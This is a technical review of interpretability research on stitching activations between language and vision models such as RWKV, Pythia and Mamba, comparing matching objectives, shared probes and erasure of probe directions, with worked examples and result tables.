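Pythia→RWKV was nearly as good as RWKV on Alpaca, but its perplexity on WikiText was four times RWKV's. Longer texts did not cause this gap, since Pythia→RWKV's WikiText perplexity fell to 34.78 with 2,048 tokens.

The adapter was trained only on Alpaca, so it looks like another map that fails on unfamiliar text. Kotama and colleagues replaced it with an affine map fitted on other WikiText articles, and Pythia→RWKV improved from 45.00 to 21.73. For RWKV→Pythia, the affine map was no better than the adapter, even though it was also fitted on WikiText. Unfamiliar text therefore explains much of the loss for Pythia→RWKV, but there must be another problem when Pythia is the receiving model.

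### R² did not predict which joined model worked

In the RWKV→Pythia models, R² hardly changed with depth (0.570 after 5 blocks and 0.567 after 25), while accuracy on SciQ fell from 70.9% to 51.1%. Joining after 17 blocks gave the highest R², but accuracy on ARC-Easy was 11 points lower than when joining after 5. In the Pythia→RWKV models, joining after 5 blocks gave the best accuracy on ARC-Easy but one of the lowest R² scores.

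Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, report a starker case involving only Transformers. They fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, with an R² of 0.88 on activations scaled to length one. Then, on questions that take several steps of reasoning, they replaced the larger model's activations two thirds of the way through the network with activations mapped from the smaller model. The share of answers containing the right word or phrase dropped from 8.8% to 0.3%.

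Part of the problem was that the converted vectors were too short, with a length of about 0.85 compared with 68.7 for the model's own, but correcting the length raised the score only to 0.8%. Putting the model's own activations back in the same way left the score at 8.8%, so the procedure itself did no harm. The task was nearly too hard for these models even without the map, so it is a poor measure of how much useful information the map preserved. It is still striking that a map with an R² of 0.88 between two Pythia models lost most of the accuracy, while maps with an R² below 0.61 between RWKV and Pythia kept most of it in several cases.

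Kotama and colleagues restored the mean and scale of every dimension, whereas Zhang and Xin corrected only the overall length. Nobody has yet tested whether this difference accounts for the result. Linear maps can work within the Pythia family, since Chen and colleagues joined two smaller Pythia models with a moderate loss.

R² gives little weight to low-variance directions, which the receiving layers may depend on. Later layers can also magnify an error. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this in vision Transformers. The converted activations were very close to the receiving model's own at the join, but the final activations were much further apart, especially when the join was early and many layers followed. Training the map to match the final activations, rather than those at the join, reduced this difference. Magnified errors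 can't be the main problem for RWKV→Pythia, however, because its early joins worked best.

### Whether the map has to be nonlinear

The adapter is nonlinear, since its best affine approximation explains 87 to 88% of the variance in its output. Whether it needs to be nonlinear is less clear and seems to depend on the direction.

When Kotama and colleagues replaced the adapter with an affine map, the accuracy of the RWKV→Pythia models fell by 8 to 23 points. After 5 blocks, for example, SciQ accuracy fell from 70.9% to 47.5%. The replacement made little difference for Pythia→RWKV, where accuracy changes ranged from a 2.0-point drop to a 3.4-point gain.

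Switching off the nonlinear part of the trained adapter cut accuracy by 11 to 40 points in both directions and made R² negative. This is not strong evidence that the map must be nonlinear, because the linear parts had been trained together with the nonlinear part and relied on it. Running the nonlinear part at a quarter of its strength gave an even lower R² than switching it off. The affine maps are the better test because they were fitted to work alone, and they show that Pythia→RWKV does not need a nonlinear map.

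For RWKV→Pythia, it is unclear whether the affine maps were less accurate because they are linear, since they also had less training data than the adapter and a different objective. A fair comparison would use a linear adapter trained in exactly the same way, preferably with more than one random seed, because all the results come from an adapter trained with a single seed.

The evidence from Mamba is even weaker. In *Pretrained Hybrids with MAD Skills*, Roberts, Guo and colleagues (2024) combined Mamba-370M with Pythia-410M by running blocks of both side by side and mixing their outputs. They report that linear maps with a shortcut that lets part of each vector through unconverted were sufficient. But they gave the combined model new embeddings and a new readout and fine-tuned all of its weights, so the blocks could adapt to errors in the linear maps, unlike the frozen blocks of RWKV and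 Pythia.

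## Stitched models that perform well without a shared representation

A close fit between activations did not guarantee that RWKV and Pythia would work well when joined. Conversely, two networks can perform well together even though they represent different things, particularly if the researcher trained the map to do well on the task.

### Direct matching and task-loss matching

Let f be the first layers of the sending network, g₁ the first layers of the receiving network, and g₂ the receiver's remaining layers. The researcher keeps all of these frozen and fits only the map T. For inputs x with correct answers y, direct matching minimises the average of

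‖T(f(x)) − g₁(x)‖²,

and task-loss matching minimises the average of

loss(g₂(T(f(x))), y).

Direct matching needs no correct answers, and least squares solves it if T is affine. Task-loss matching requires gradient descent through the receiver's frozen layers. Its objective doesn't contain g₁, so it doesn't require the converted activations to match those the receiver normally produces.

The terms "task-loss matching" and "direct matching" come from Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*. They joined convolutional image networks that differed only in their random initialization. With task-loss matching, an affine map kept almost all of ResNet-20's accuracy. Direct matching kept much less, and at several layers the accuracy collapsed.

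A small example shows why accuracy is a poor guide. Suppose that the receiver's own activations are (1, 1) for pictures of cats and (−1, −1) for pictures of dogs. Its remaining layers use only the first coordinate, h₁, and give "cat" a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−h₁)). The sender's activation is a single number s, which is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Here are four possible maps:

| Map | Converted activation for a cat | Distance from the receiver's own | Task loss |
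|---|---|---|---|
| (s, s) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.313 |
| (10s, −10s) | (10, −10) | 14.2 | 0.00005 |
| (s, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.313 |
| (0, s) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.693 |

Direct matching selects the first map, which reproduces the receiver's activations exactly. Task-loss matching selects the second, because a larger h₁ raises the probability the receiver assigns to the right answer. The receiver never produces activations like (10, −10), but the joined model has a lower loss than the receiver alone.

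### Layers that matched other layers better than themselves

Any measure of similarity should rate a layer as most similar to itself. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) tested whether stitching meets this requirement. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision Transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10, each from a different random initialization. They then used affine maps to join every block of each network to every block of that network, which amounts to skipping or repeating some blocks. They also joined different networks of the same type to check whether each block best matched the one at the same depth.

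The table shows how often each method picked the right block:

| Method | Same network: ResNet-18 | Same network: ViT-Ti | Two networks: ResNet-18 | Two networks: ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, by accuracy | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, by closeness of fit | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
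| Random choice | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

The same-network test is easy for direct matching, because the identity map reproduces a block's activations perfectly. Task-loss matching also started from the identity map, but training moved the map away from it. The 24% partly reflects near-ties, since the joined networks were highly accurate for many pairs of blocks and small differences decided which pair came first. But near-ties between distant blocks are also a problem for a similarity measure. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, had already warned that trained maps could join late layers of one small ResNet to much earlier layers of another with high accuracy, possibly by producing activations unlike the receiving network's own.

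Balogh and Jelasity tested that explanation. For each block, they trained a detector to distinguish the receiver's normal activations from its activations for unrelated images. They then measured how well the detector separated converted activations from normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With task-loss matching, most scores were close to 1, even though the joined networks were usually accurate. In the vision Transformers, this happened even when the map joined matching blocks. With direct matching, the converted activations looked abnormal only when the joined network's accuracy was low.

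Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching as a compromise between comparing activations and comparing behaviour. Their case is strong for ResNets but weaker for the vision Transformers, where direct matching identified the corresponding block in another network only 12% of the time when they judged it by accuracy, barely more often than chance.

### Joining networks trained on unrelated tasks

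Balogh and Jelasity's networks had all learned the same task from the same images, but Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, used task-loss matching to stitch together networks that could not have learned the same things.

The first experiment used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. The receiver had learned to recognise digits whose background colours were random, so colour did not help it. One of the senders had learned only from plain patches of colour, with no digits. The map was trained on pictures in which every digit had its own colour. The joined network was more accurate than the receiver alone at all five places where the two were connected. A researcher who knew only these accuracies would have concluded that the two networks represent the same information, although the sender used colour and the receiver used shape.

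The sender's activations might still have contained information about the digit, since the pictures showed one. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained and tested a map on plain colour patches, using a receiver trained on grey digits. The joined network classified 100% of the patches correctly at every join, compared with 99% for the receiver on its own digits.

They then replaced the sender's activations with artificial ones. They drew one random vector for each of the ten digits and added noise to make 6,000 examples per digit. A map trained on these examples again made the receiver fully accurate.

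This works because the examples form well-separated clusters. Ten random vectors in nine or more dimensions are almost certainly affinely independent, so some affine map sends them to any ten points, including the receiver's average activation for each digit. This argument is exact for a layer with a single vector per picture. The map only has to match clusters to classes, regardless of what the clusters contain. When Smith and colleagues increased the noise until the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell.

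Another test used a learned map to join a single network, trained on grey digits, to itself, but with all the labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 had to come out as an 8. The joined network matched the original's accuracy, especially when the join was at a later layer. A network that can tell 7 from 8 must represent the two digits differently, so the map was creating the correspondence that the labels required rather than finding an existing one.

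Smith and colleagues repeated the experiments with larger networks (ResNet-50) trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Stylized ImageNet is a version with altered textures, which pushes a network to rely on shape. The birdsong network classified spectrograms of recordings into ten species, so Smith and colleagues paired it with ten ImageNet classes. The last column gives the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except that they tested the Stylized ImageNet receiver on ordinary photographs.

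| Input → receiver | Joined before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the classifier | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters → ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet → birdsong | 15.4% | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.4% | 61.5% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

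The birdsong result is less surprising than it sounds, because the joined network beat the receiver only when the join came immediately before the last layer, a linear classifier. A map followed by a linear classifier is itself a linear classifier, so the 88.4% mainly shows that a linear classifier can separate ten kinds of photograph using the ImageNet network's features. The random clusters are stronger evidence because they passed through several of the receiver's frozen blocks.

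The failures are hard to interpret. Stylized → ImageNet may have failed because the Stylized network does not separate its classes well enough. Smith and colleagues trained each of these maps for only 20 epochs without tuning, so some of the early joins might have succeeded with longer training.

### What carries over to language models

These experiments used image networks and one audio network, with at most 1,000 classes and often only ten. Next-token prediction is much harder to do with arbitrary clusters, because an affine map from 768 dimensions can send at most 769 points to arbitrarily chosen targets, while a language model has to give suitable probabilities to about 50,000 tokens after an unlimited variety of texts. Good next-token predictions on varied text are therefore better evidence of a shared representation than a high score on ten classes.

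Many language tasks, however, have only a few possible answers, so a map from Mamba to Pythia trained on yes-or-no questions would only have to separate two groups of texts. Joining the models after the last block would also be uninformative, even with next-token prediction, because a trained map followed by Pythia's readout is a new linear readout for Mamba. Good performance would show only that Mamba's final states are good for predicting text, which is already known.

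Kotama and colleagues joined RWKV and Pythia without training on a task, so their result is less exposed to this problem, although their adapter was more flexible than an affine map. Matching activations directly does not fully prevent the problem, however. In one experiment, Smith and colleagues joined the encoder of a network that reconstructs pictures of clothes to the decoder of one that reconstructs digits. They trained the map only to match internal activations, and the stitched network turned clothes into digit-like images. But they had first paired the clothing pictures with digits in a way that made the activations fit. Kotama and colleagues had no such freedom because they paired activations from the same token of the same text.

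### Matching the receiver's later activations

Direct matching has the opposite weakness, since it penalises differences that have no effect on the receiver's output. In the cat-and-dog example, the maps (s, 0) and (0, s) are equally far from the receiver's own activations, but the first leaves the receiver's answers unchanged while the second reduces its accuracy to chance. If an affine map cannot reproduce every coordinate, direct matching may fail to preserve the ones that affect the output.

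Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, propose to match the receiver's later activations as well. Let a_l(x) be the receiver's own activation at layer l and â_l(x) the activation at the same layer of the joined network. Functional latent alignment minimises the average of

‖â_l(x) − a_l(x)‖ / ‖a_l(x)‖

over the inputs and over every layer from the join to the last one before the output. Dividing by the length of a_l(x) stops layers with large activations from dominating. The objective leaves out the output itself, so that the map cannot simply be tuned to produce correct answers. It still penalises harmless differences at the join, but they count for less, because they disappear from the terms for later layers.

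Athanasiadis and colleagues compared the methods on image classifiers. In one test, they added a small marker indicating the class to each picture used to train the maps. Neither original network had been trained with such markers. Maps trained with task-loss matching relied on the markers and lost accuracy on ordinary pictures, while those trained with direct matching and functional latent alignment stayed accurate. In another test, they trained maps on pictures with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. Task-loss matching gave the joined network some resistance to these changes, although neither original network had any, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

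However, functional latent alignment also exploited markers whose position gave away the class when the researchers joined late layers of an ImageNet network to a CIFAR-10 network. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2026), a later version of the paper, attributes such failures to a more basic problem: stitching does not check which changes to the input each network ignores. Stitching can therefore make a network that relies on colour and ignores shape look like one that does the opposite, if every training picture has the right combination of colour and shape.

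Functional latent alignment also complicates Balogh and Jelasity's explanation. It keeps the receiver's later activations close to normal, yet it still successfully joined late layers to much earlier ones. Athanasiadis and colleagues conclude that late layers retain much of what another network's earlier layers supply. If so, abnormal activations only partly explain why distant layers can be joined. But an early layer and a late one can share enough information to be joined without representing the same stage of processing, so a good join between block 6 of Pythia and block 20 of Mamba would not show that the two blocks do the same job.

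Matching later activations can also show that a join failed because of how the map was trained. Mai and colleagues joined two vision Transformers after the second of 24 layers. With task-loss matching, the joined model classified 25.1% of images correctly. With a map trained to match the receiver's final activations, it reached 51.4%, between the two models' own scores of 46.7% and 53.5%. A working map therefore existed, but gradient descent on the task loss had not found it. This weakens Balogh and Jelasity's suggestion that task-loss matching is still suitable for showing that two networks are not similar.

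### Model Alignment Search

Ordinary stitching replaces the receiver's whole activation, so a map can succeed by producing just one workable vector for each answer. Grant's Model Alignment Search is a stricter test. It searches for a small part of each network's activation that determines behaviour, and requires these parts to be interchangeable in both directions.

Each network gets its own matrix Q, a rotation or reflection times a scale factor. Multiplying an activation by Q should put the information that determines behaviour in the first k coordinates and everything else in the rest. For activations h₁ from network 1 and h₂ from network 2, both with the same number of dimensions, the procedure is:

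1. Compute Q₁h₁ and Q₂h₂.
2. Replace the first k coordinates of Q₁h₁ with those of Q₂h₂.
3. Multiply the result by Q₁⁻¹, put it back into network 1, and let the network continue.

As a formula, the new activation is

h₁′ = Q₁⁻¹[(I − D)Q₁h₁ + DQ₂h₂],

where D is a diagonal matrix with ones in the first k places and zeros elsewhere. Training adjusts Q₁ and Q₂, with both networks frozen, until network 1 behaves as it should with the transplanted information. It does the same for swaps from network 1 to network 2 and for swaps between two inputs to the same network. The swaps within a network help to separate the information that matters from the rest. The score is the network's accuracy after swaps that were not part of the training, in whichever direction works worst.

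Grant tested this mainly on counting. In the main task, a network reads between 1 and 20 items of three types, followed by a trigger. It must then produce one response token per item and stop. If network 1 has two responses left to produce and receives the count from a point where network 2 has five left, network 1 should produce five more.

The networks were small and had over 99.99% accuracy. They were two-layer Transformers, gated recurrent units (GRUs) and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). GRUs and LSTMs are older recurrent designs in which the new state depends nonlinearly on the old one, unlike in an SSM. Grant did not test Mamba.

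Swaps of as few as four dimensions worked well between two GRUs trained on the same task from different starting points. Ordinary stitching between them worked almost perfectly with a map of rank 2, which supports the view that stitching is less demanding than swapping. Transfer was worse between GRUs that had learned different tasks, such as giving the exact count or rounding it to a multiple of three, which indicates that these networks encoded the numbers differently.

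Swaps between a GRU and a Transformer worked well for the input embeddings but poorly for the hidden states, although CKA suggested that the hidden states were similar. Grant's explanation is that the GRU carries the count forward in its recurrent state, while the Transformer recomputes it from earlier tokens at every step. Changing the Transformer's activation at one token therefore does not change the count it uses later.

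The same problem could arise with Mamba. A failed swap between Mamba's state and one token of a Transformer's residual stream might show only that the two models store the information in different places. Grant describes a variant that swaps activations at every token up to a chosen point, which is better suited to models that attend to earlier tokens, and uses it to compare copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Transformer fine-tuned to be toxic or non-toxic. Swaps worked better between toxic copies than between toxic and non-toxic ones, but swaps between non-toxic copies did not work significantly better than mixed swaps. Because this test used copies of the same Transformer, the method has been only partly successful across architectures, and only in small networks.

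Swapping coordinates can also produce activations that a network never normally has. If a network's activations fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found departures from normal activations with three common ways of altering them. These departures are harmless if they lie in directions that the later layers ignore, but misleading if they trigger computations that normal inputs never do, because the network may then give the predicted answer for the wrong reason. Adding a training term that pulls altered activations towards normal ones reduced the departures in a 7-billion-parameter language model without lowering the accuracy of the swaps.

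### Controls for joining Mamba to a Transformer

A researcher who joins Mamba to a Transformer and gets good results would need to rule out several other explanations. Each control in the table detects one of them:

| Control | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| Replace the sender with an untrained copy | The map is powerful enough to do the task by itself |
| Join each model to itself with the same kind of map and the same training | The improvement comes from training the map and not from the other model |
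| Fit a map from the sender's token embeddings, before its first block | The sender's blocks contribute nothing |
| Skip the receiver's remaining blocks and go straight to its readout | The receiver's blocks contribute nothing |
| Use converted vectors from other texts with the same word at that position | The models share only the identity of the current word |
| Train a detector on the receiver's normal activations, at the join and at later layers | The map produces activations that the receiver never normally has |
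| Join many pairs of layers, in both directions | The method gives high scores to almost any pair |
| Test on text in which two cues disagree | The models use different cues that happened to agree in training |
| Put the receiver's own activations back in the same way | The procedure itself damages the receiver, so a failure says nothing about the sender |

Grammatical number can be used to test whether two models rely on different cues. In "The key near the door is", both nouns are singular, so a model could choose the verb using either the subject or the nearest noun. A map trained only on such sentences could join a model that uses one cue to a model that uses the other. "The key near the doors" distinguishes the two cues, because agreement with the subject gives "is" and agreement with the nearest noun gives "are".

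Zhang and Xin's experiment with two Pythia models shows why vectors from the wrong text are a useful comparison. When converted activations replaced the larger model's own, it scored 0.8% with activations from the right questions and 0.5 to 0.6% with activations from the wrong ones, so the right ones contributed almost nothing. When a small amount of the converted vector was added to the larger model's activation instead, the model scored 9.3%, compared with 8.8% with no added vector, a difference within the margin of error. The larger model had also received the whole question as input.

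## Reading and erasing the same quantity in Mamba and Pythia

A stitching result always depends partly on the map. The alternative, a shared readout, can take three quite different forms:

- Separate probes. The researcher trains a probe on each model, with the same labels and the same procedure, and compares their accuracy. Each probe has its own weights.
- A shared head. A projection E_m turns each model's activation h_m into a vector in a common space, and a single set of probe weights W reads that vector. The scores are W E_m h_m. (Here h_m is any activation vector, not specifically the recurrent state.)
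- The vocabulary. Both models assign probabilities to the same tokens, so the researcher can compare how much a change to each model's activations alters the probability of, say, "are". Each model uses the readout matrix that it learned in training.

Paulo and colleagues compared output probabilities when they steered Mamba and BTLM. Researchers can also use the vocabulary to choose directions to compare, such as the one that most raises a given token's probability in each model. A shared head looks like the closest comparison of the three, but how much it shares depends on how the researcher fits the projections.

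### What a shared head determines

Take any invertible matrix G, replace every projection E_m with G E_m, and replace W with W G⁻¹. The scores become

(W G⁻¹)(G E_m) h_m = W E_m h_m,

so no score changes for any model or any text. The vectors in the common space do change, from E_m h_m to G E_m h_m. Their lengths and angles are therefore as arbitrary as those of the final states in two models with equal logits.

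Adding δ to h_m changes the scores by W E_m δ, which is the same for every G. Suppose that W is (1, 0), a change in Pythia becomes (1, 1) in the common space, and a change in Mamba becomes (1, −1). The two changes are orthogonal, and each raises the score by 1. With G = diag(10, 1), they become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. W becomes (0.1, 0), so each change still raises the score by 1. A researcher can report that the effects are equal, but not that the changes are orthogonal or nearly parallel, because the angle between them depends on G.

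Adding any matrix N_m with W N_m = 0 to a model's projection also leaves every score unchanged, and N_m can be different for each model. A head for a single yes-or-no property has only one row, so it compares one number per activation and ignores the rest of the common space. Lee and Kondor formalize this with the probe-visible quotient, which treats two activations as the same if every probe in a given set gives the same output for both. They prove that when two models have the same outputs, their quotients correspond in a natural way that doesn't depend on either model's coordinates.

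### When sharing the head imposes no constraint

If the researcher trains the projections on the labels, a shared head can fit any two models that separate probes can fit. Suppose two separate probes have weights V₁ and V₂, each with K rows. If the common space has K dimensions, W is the identity matrix, E₁ = V₁ and E₂ = V₂, then W E_m = V_m, so the "shared" head reproduces both probes exactly, however differently the models encode the property. A nonlinear projection makes the problem worse, because it can compute the property from information about the words even if neither model has computed it. Task-loss matching has the same weakness.

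The remedy is to fit the projections without labels and freeze them before training the head. Kim, Mun and Han (2026) did this with Transformers in *One Adapter Pair per Model*. They fitted an encoder and a decoder for each of four models on ordinary text, so that activations for the same text landed close together in a common space. They then trained one probe for each of nine properties, such as toxicity and sentiment, on activations from all four models. These shared probes had a mean AUROC (the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one) of 0.966, compared with 0.963 for separate probes. On a fifth Transformer, which they connected later without labels, the same probes scored 0.959.

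The toxicity scores are too easy to get because the toxic texts were online comments and the non-toxic ones were news articles, so a probe could score close to 1 by recognising the source. For sentiment and emotion, the positive and negative examples came from the same dataset. The shared probes still scored 0.86 to 0.96 on sentiment and 0.81 to 0.89 on emotion, about the same as separate probes, so the main result does not depend on the easy cases. However, it does depend on the choice of models. Kim and colleagues compared nine candidate Transformers with a reference model and rejected five because a linear map found the matching text less than 5% of the time.

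In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) avoid learned projections. They describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a few hundred fixed reference texts, but they too tested only Transformers.

No published experiment appears to have trained one head across a Transformer and an SSM. The closest is *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), which used a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues used one dictionary for four Transformers, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. They then froze the dictionary and attached Qwen3.5-2B, a hybrid in which three of every four blocks use linear attention, a recurrent method related to SSMs. The shared dictionary explained 97% as much variance in the hybrid's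 activations as a dictionary trained for that model alone.

This is encouraging for Mamba, but Ognev and colleagues note that some of their agreement scores may come directly from the training objective. They also distinguish what a feature responds to from what it does. Among the four Transformers, scores for how strongly each feature influences the output had a mean correlation of only 0.48 between models.

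A researcher could easily set up the same experiment with a probe for Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B, because the rotations that Gabriel and colleagues fitted without labels could serve as the projections. The researcher would freeze the rotations, train the shared head W on labelled texts from both models, and compare its accuracy with that of separate probes. If the shared head were nearly as accurate, the researcher could change each model's activations and compare the effects on the scores. Repeating these steps with untrained copies of both models would show how much of the accuracy comes from the words alone.

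### Three tasks with a known answer at every token

Jiang compared the two architectures with separate probes, on artificial tasks in which the right answer is known after every token:

- Parity: the input is a string of zeros and ones, and the answer is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
- Permutations: each token swaps two of three objects or rotates all three, and the answer is which of the six possible orders they are now in.
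- Brackets: the input is a sequence of opening and closing brackets of two types, and the answer is how many are currently open, from 0 to 10.

Jiang first trained small models, including a Transformer, Mamba, Mamba-2, an LSTM and a GRU, on sequences of 40 tokens. Each had four blocks and 128 dimensions. Jiang also replaced the token embeddings and output layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, then fine-tuned each model on the same tasks with four random seeds. The results for these larger models therefore describe pretrained networks adapted to artificial tasks and don't show how the networks process English.

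At each block, a linear probe used the residual stream to predict the answer the model had learned to give.

### Two outputs from a Mamba block

To test whether a model uses what a probe reads, the researcher has to change the vector that the probe was trained on. Let r_i be the residual stream after block i and u_i the block's update, so that

r_i = r_(i−1) + u_i.

A Mamba block's code returns u_i and r_(i−1). The variable that holds r_(i−1), the stream from one block earlier, is called "residual", so it is easy to save by mistake instead of the true stream. Jiang found that the two differed by 31% in the middle of the stack and by more than 90% at either end, measured as the length of their difference divided by the length of the true stream.

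Because of the same split, ablating a direction w by projecting it out of u_i alone would leave whatever r_(i−1) already contained along w. To remove w from the stream, the researcher has to compute the ablated sum, r_i′, and make the block return u_i′ = r_i′ − r_(i−1).

In Pythia's code, the list of saved activations holds the stream before each block, then one entry from after the final normalisation. It therefore omits the unnormalised stream after the last block, which is what an ablation of that block changes. Mamba's list starts one step later than Pythia's, so entries with the same number come from different depths.

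These mistakes can reverse a finding without causing an error message. Jiang had previously concluded that deleting the probe's direction did little harm at any block of the fine-tuned Mamba, but that ablation had changed a different vector from the one the probe read. When the probe and the ablation used the same vector, deleting one direction after block 20 of 24 removed 46% of the model's above-chance accuracy on brackets.

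Reading the recurrent state instead of the stream can give a completely different result. Wagh and Singh trained probes on the raw final state of Mamba-130M and found that the probes always predicted the most common class. Wang and Reid used another method on Mamba-2 and recovered more information from the state than from the stream. So a failed probe on the state is weak evidence that the state lacks the information.

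### Why deleting one direction does not delete the information

Researchers often delete a probe's direction while the model runs and treat the resulting loss of accuracy as a measure of how much the model needs the property. This is unreliable because the deletion can leave the property readable. When Jiang retrained probes after such deletions, their accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probes' accuracy in 58 of 60 runs with the small models. It stayed at 1.000 for the small Transformer on brackets and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for the small Mamba on parity.

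Jiang explains this with a two-dimensional example. Suppose that a model stores the answer y, which is 1 or −1, twice:

h = (y, y).

A probe that reads the first coordinate has direction w = (1, 0). Deleting that direction gives h′ = (0, y). The old probe then always outputs zero, but a new probe can recover y exactly from the second coordinate. If the model's later layers use the first coordinate, its accuracy collapses, and if they use the second, its accuracy doesn't change. In both cases the activations still contain y, so neither result shows whether the model could perform the task without y.

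The example depends on which direction the probe uses. A probe that weighted both coordinates equally would have the direction (1, 1)/√2, and deleting that direction gives (0, 0), which leaves nothing to read. More generally, for a property with two values, deleting the difference between the two class means makes the means equal. A newly trained logistic probe then achieves its lowest loss with zero weights, because the loss is convex and its gradient with respect to the weights is zero at that point. Deleting one direction can therefore be enough to hide parity from linear probes, but that direction is usually not the one used by the most accurate probe, which also has to correct for other variation in the activations.

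A probe's direction can also be a poor target because of how the activations were scaled. Jiang's probes take standardised activations as input, in which every coordinate has the same variance. Converting their weights back to the original activations means dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, which favours coordinates that hardly vary. For parity in the fine-tuned Mamba, activations varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one. Deleting it removed 0.02% of the above-chance accuracy, which is almost no evidence about whether Mamba's accuracy depends on parity.

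### Deleting directions until a probe fails

For subspace erasure, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, a method credited to Ravfogel and colleagues (2020):

1. Train a linear probe and record its direction.
2. Delete that direction from all the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until its accuracy falls to chance or the number of deleted directions reaches a fixed limit.

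The researcher then deletes all the recorded directions at once while the model runs. If they are w₁ to w_k, with unit length and at right angles to one another, the changed activation is

h′ = h − Σ_j (h·w_j) w_j.

Jiang reports the damage as a relative loss, which is the drop in accuracy divided by how far the original accuracy was above chance. If accuracy on parity, where chance is 50%, falls from 98% to 64%, the relative loss is (98 − 64) / (98 − 50) = 0.71. A loss of 1 means that accuracy has fallen to chance. Relative loss puts tasks with 2, 6 and 11 possible answers on one scale.

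Deleting 100 directions from a 128-dimensional stream could damage a model whatever those directions encode. As a control, Jiang deleted the same number of random directions at the same block. The table gives the relative loss for the small models, with the loss from random directions in brackets. For parity and permutations, Jiang deleted directions until the probe failed or the total reached 100. For the bracket task, the table shows the loss after deleting 32 directions.

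| Small model | Parity | Permutations | Brackets, 32 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.95 (0.00) | 0.97 (0.04) | 0.83 (0.04) |
| Mamba | 0.46 (0.00) | 0.97 (0.01) | 0.56 (0.03) |
| Mamba-2 | 0.97 (0.00) | 0.98 (0.02) | 0.67 (0.01) |
| LSTM | 0.97 (0.00) | 0.93 (0.00) | 0.57 (0.28) |
| GRU | 0.78 (0.02) | 0.85 (0.03) | 0.73 (0.14) |

On parity and permutations, deleting a single probe direction had reduced these models' performance by less than 5%. A researcher who relied on that test would have concluded that the models hardly use the information.

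The bracket task needs a common number of erased directions because its erasure always reached the limit of 100, and deleting even 100 random directions caused losses between 0.31 and 0.64. With 32 directions, erasing the probes' directions causes far larger losses in the Transformer and both versions of Mamba than erasing random ones. The contrast is weaker for the LSTM and the GRU.

The average for Mamba on parity hides large differences between runs. In one of the four, a new probe scored 51.4%, practically chance, after 23 directions were erased, but the model's accuracy did not fall. Jiang erased the directions after the last block, so only the output stage remained to run. Either that stage could use information that a linear probe on the stream could not, such as information that becomes linearly readable after normalisation, or the probe missed a direction that the output layer used.

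### What erasure cost the pretrained models

For Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, Jiang raised the limit to 256 directions, a third of their 768 dimensions. Jiang erased the directions at the first block where probe accuracy was within half a percentage point of its maximum.

| Task and model | Blocks used | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Relative loss | Loss from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
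| Parity, Pythia | 10–12 of 12 | 98.1% | 53.8% | 0.71 ± 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba | 23–24 of 24 | 98.0% | 63.5% | 0.89 ± 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Brackets, Pythia | 7–11 of 12 | 98.5% | 42.0% | 0.92 ± 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Brackets, Mamba | 21–24 of 24 | 98.7% | 49.2% | 0.71 ± 0.15 | 0.10 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over four fine-tuning runs. Chance is 50% for parity and 9.1% for brackets, so the probes could still recover a good deal of information after the erasure, especially on brackets. Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance before the limit. Jiang therefore treats the losses as lower bounds on those that complete erasure would cause.

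Both models clearly depend on the deleted directions for parity. But the large losses are less surprising than they look, because the probes predicted the same answer the models had learned to give, and the erasure took place near the end of each network. After the last block, only normalisation comes before the model's output layer, which is itself a linear classifier for parity. Removing what linear classifiers can read at that point should ruin the answer in almost any architecture. A more demanding test would be to erase, in an early block, an intermediate quantity that the model never has to output.

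The difference between 0.71 and 0.89 is not evidence that Mamba depends more on parity. With four runs per model and large spreads, the difference has a standard error of about 0.20. The erasure was also less complete in Mamba, so the two models did not receive the same treatment.

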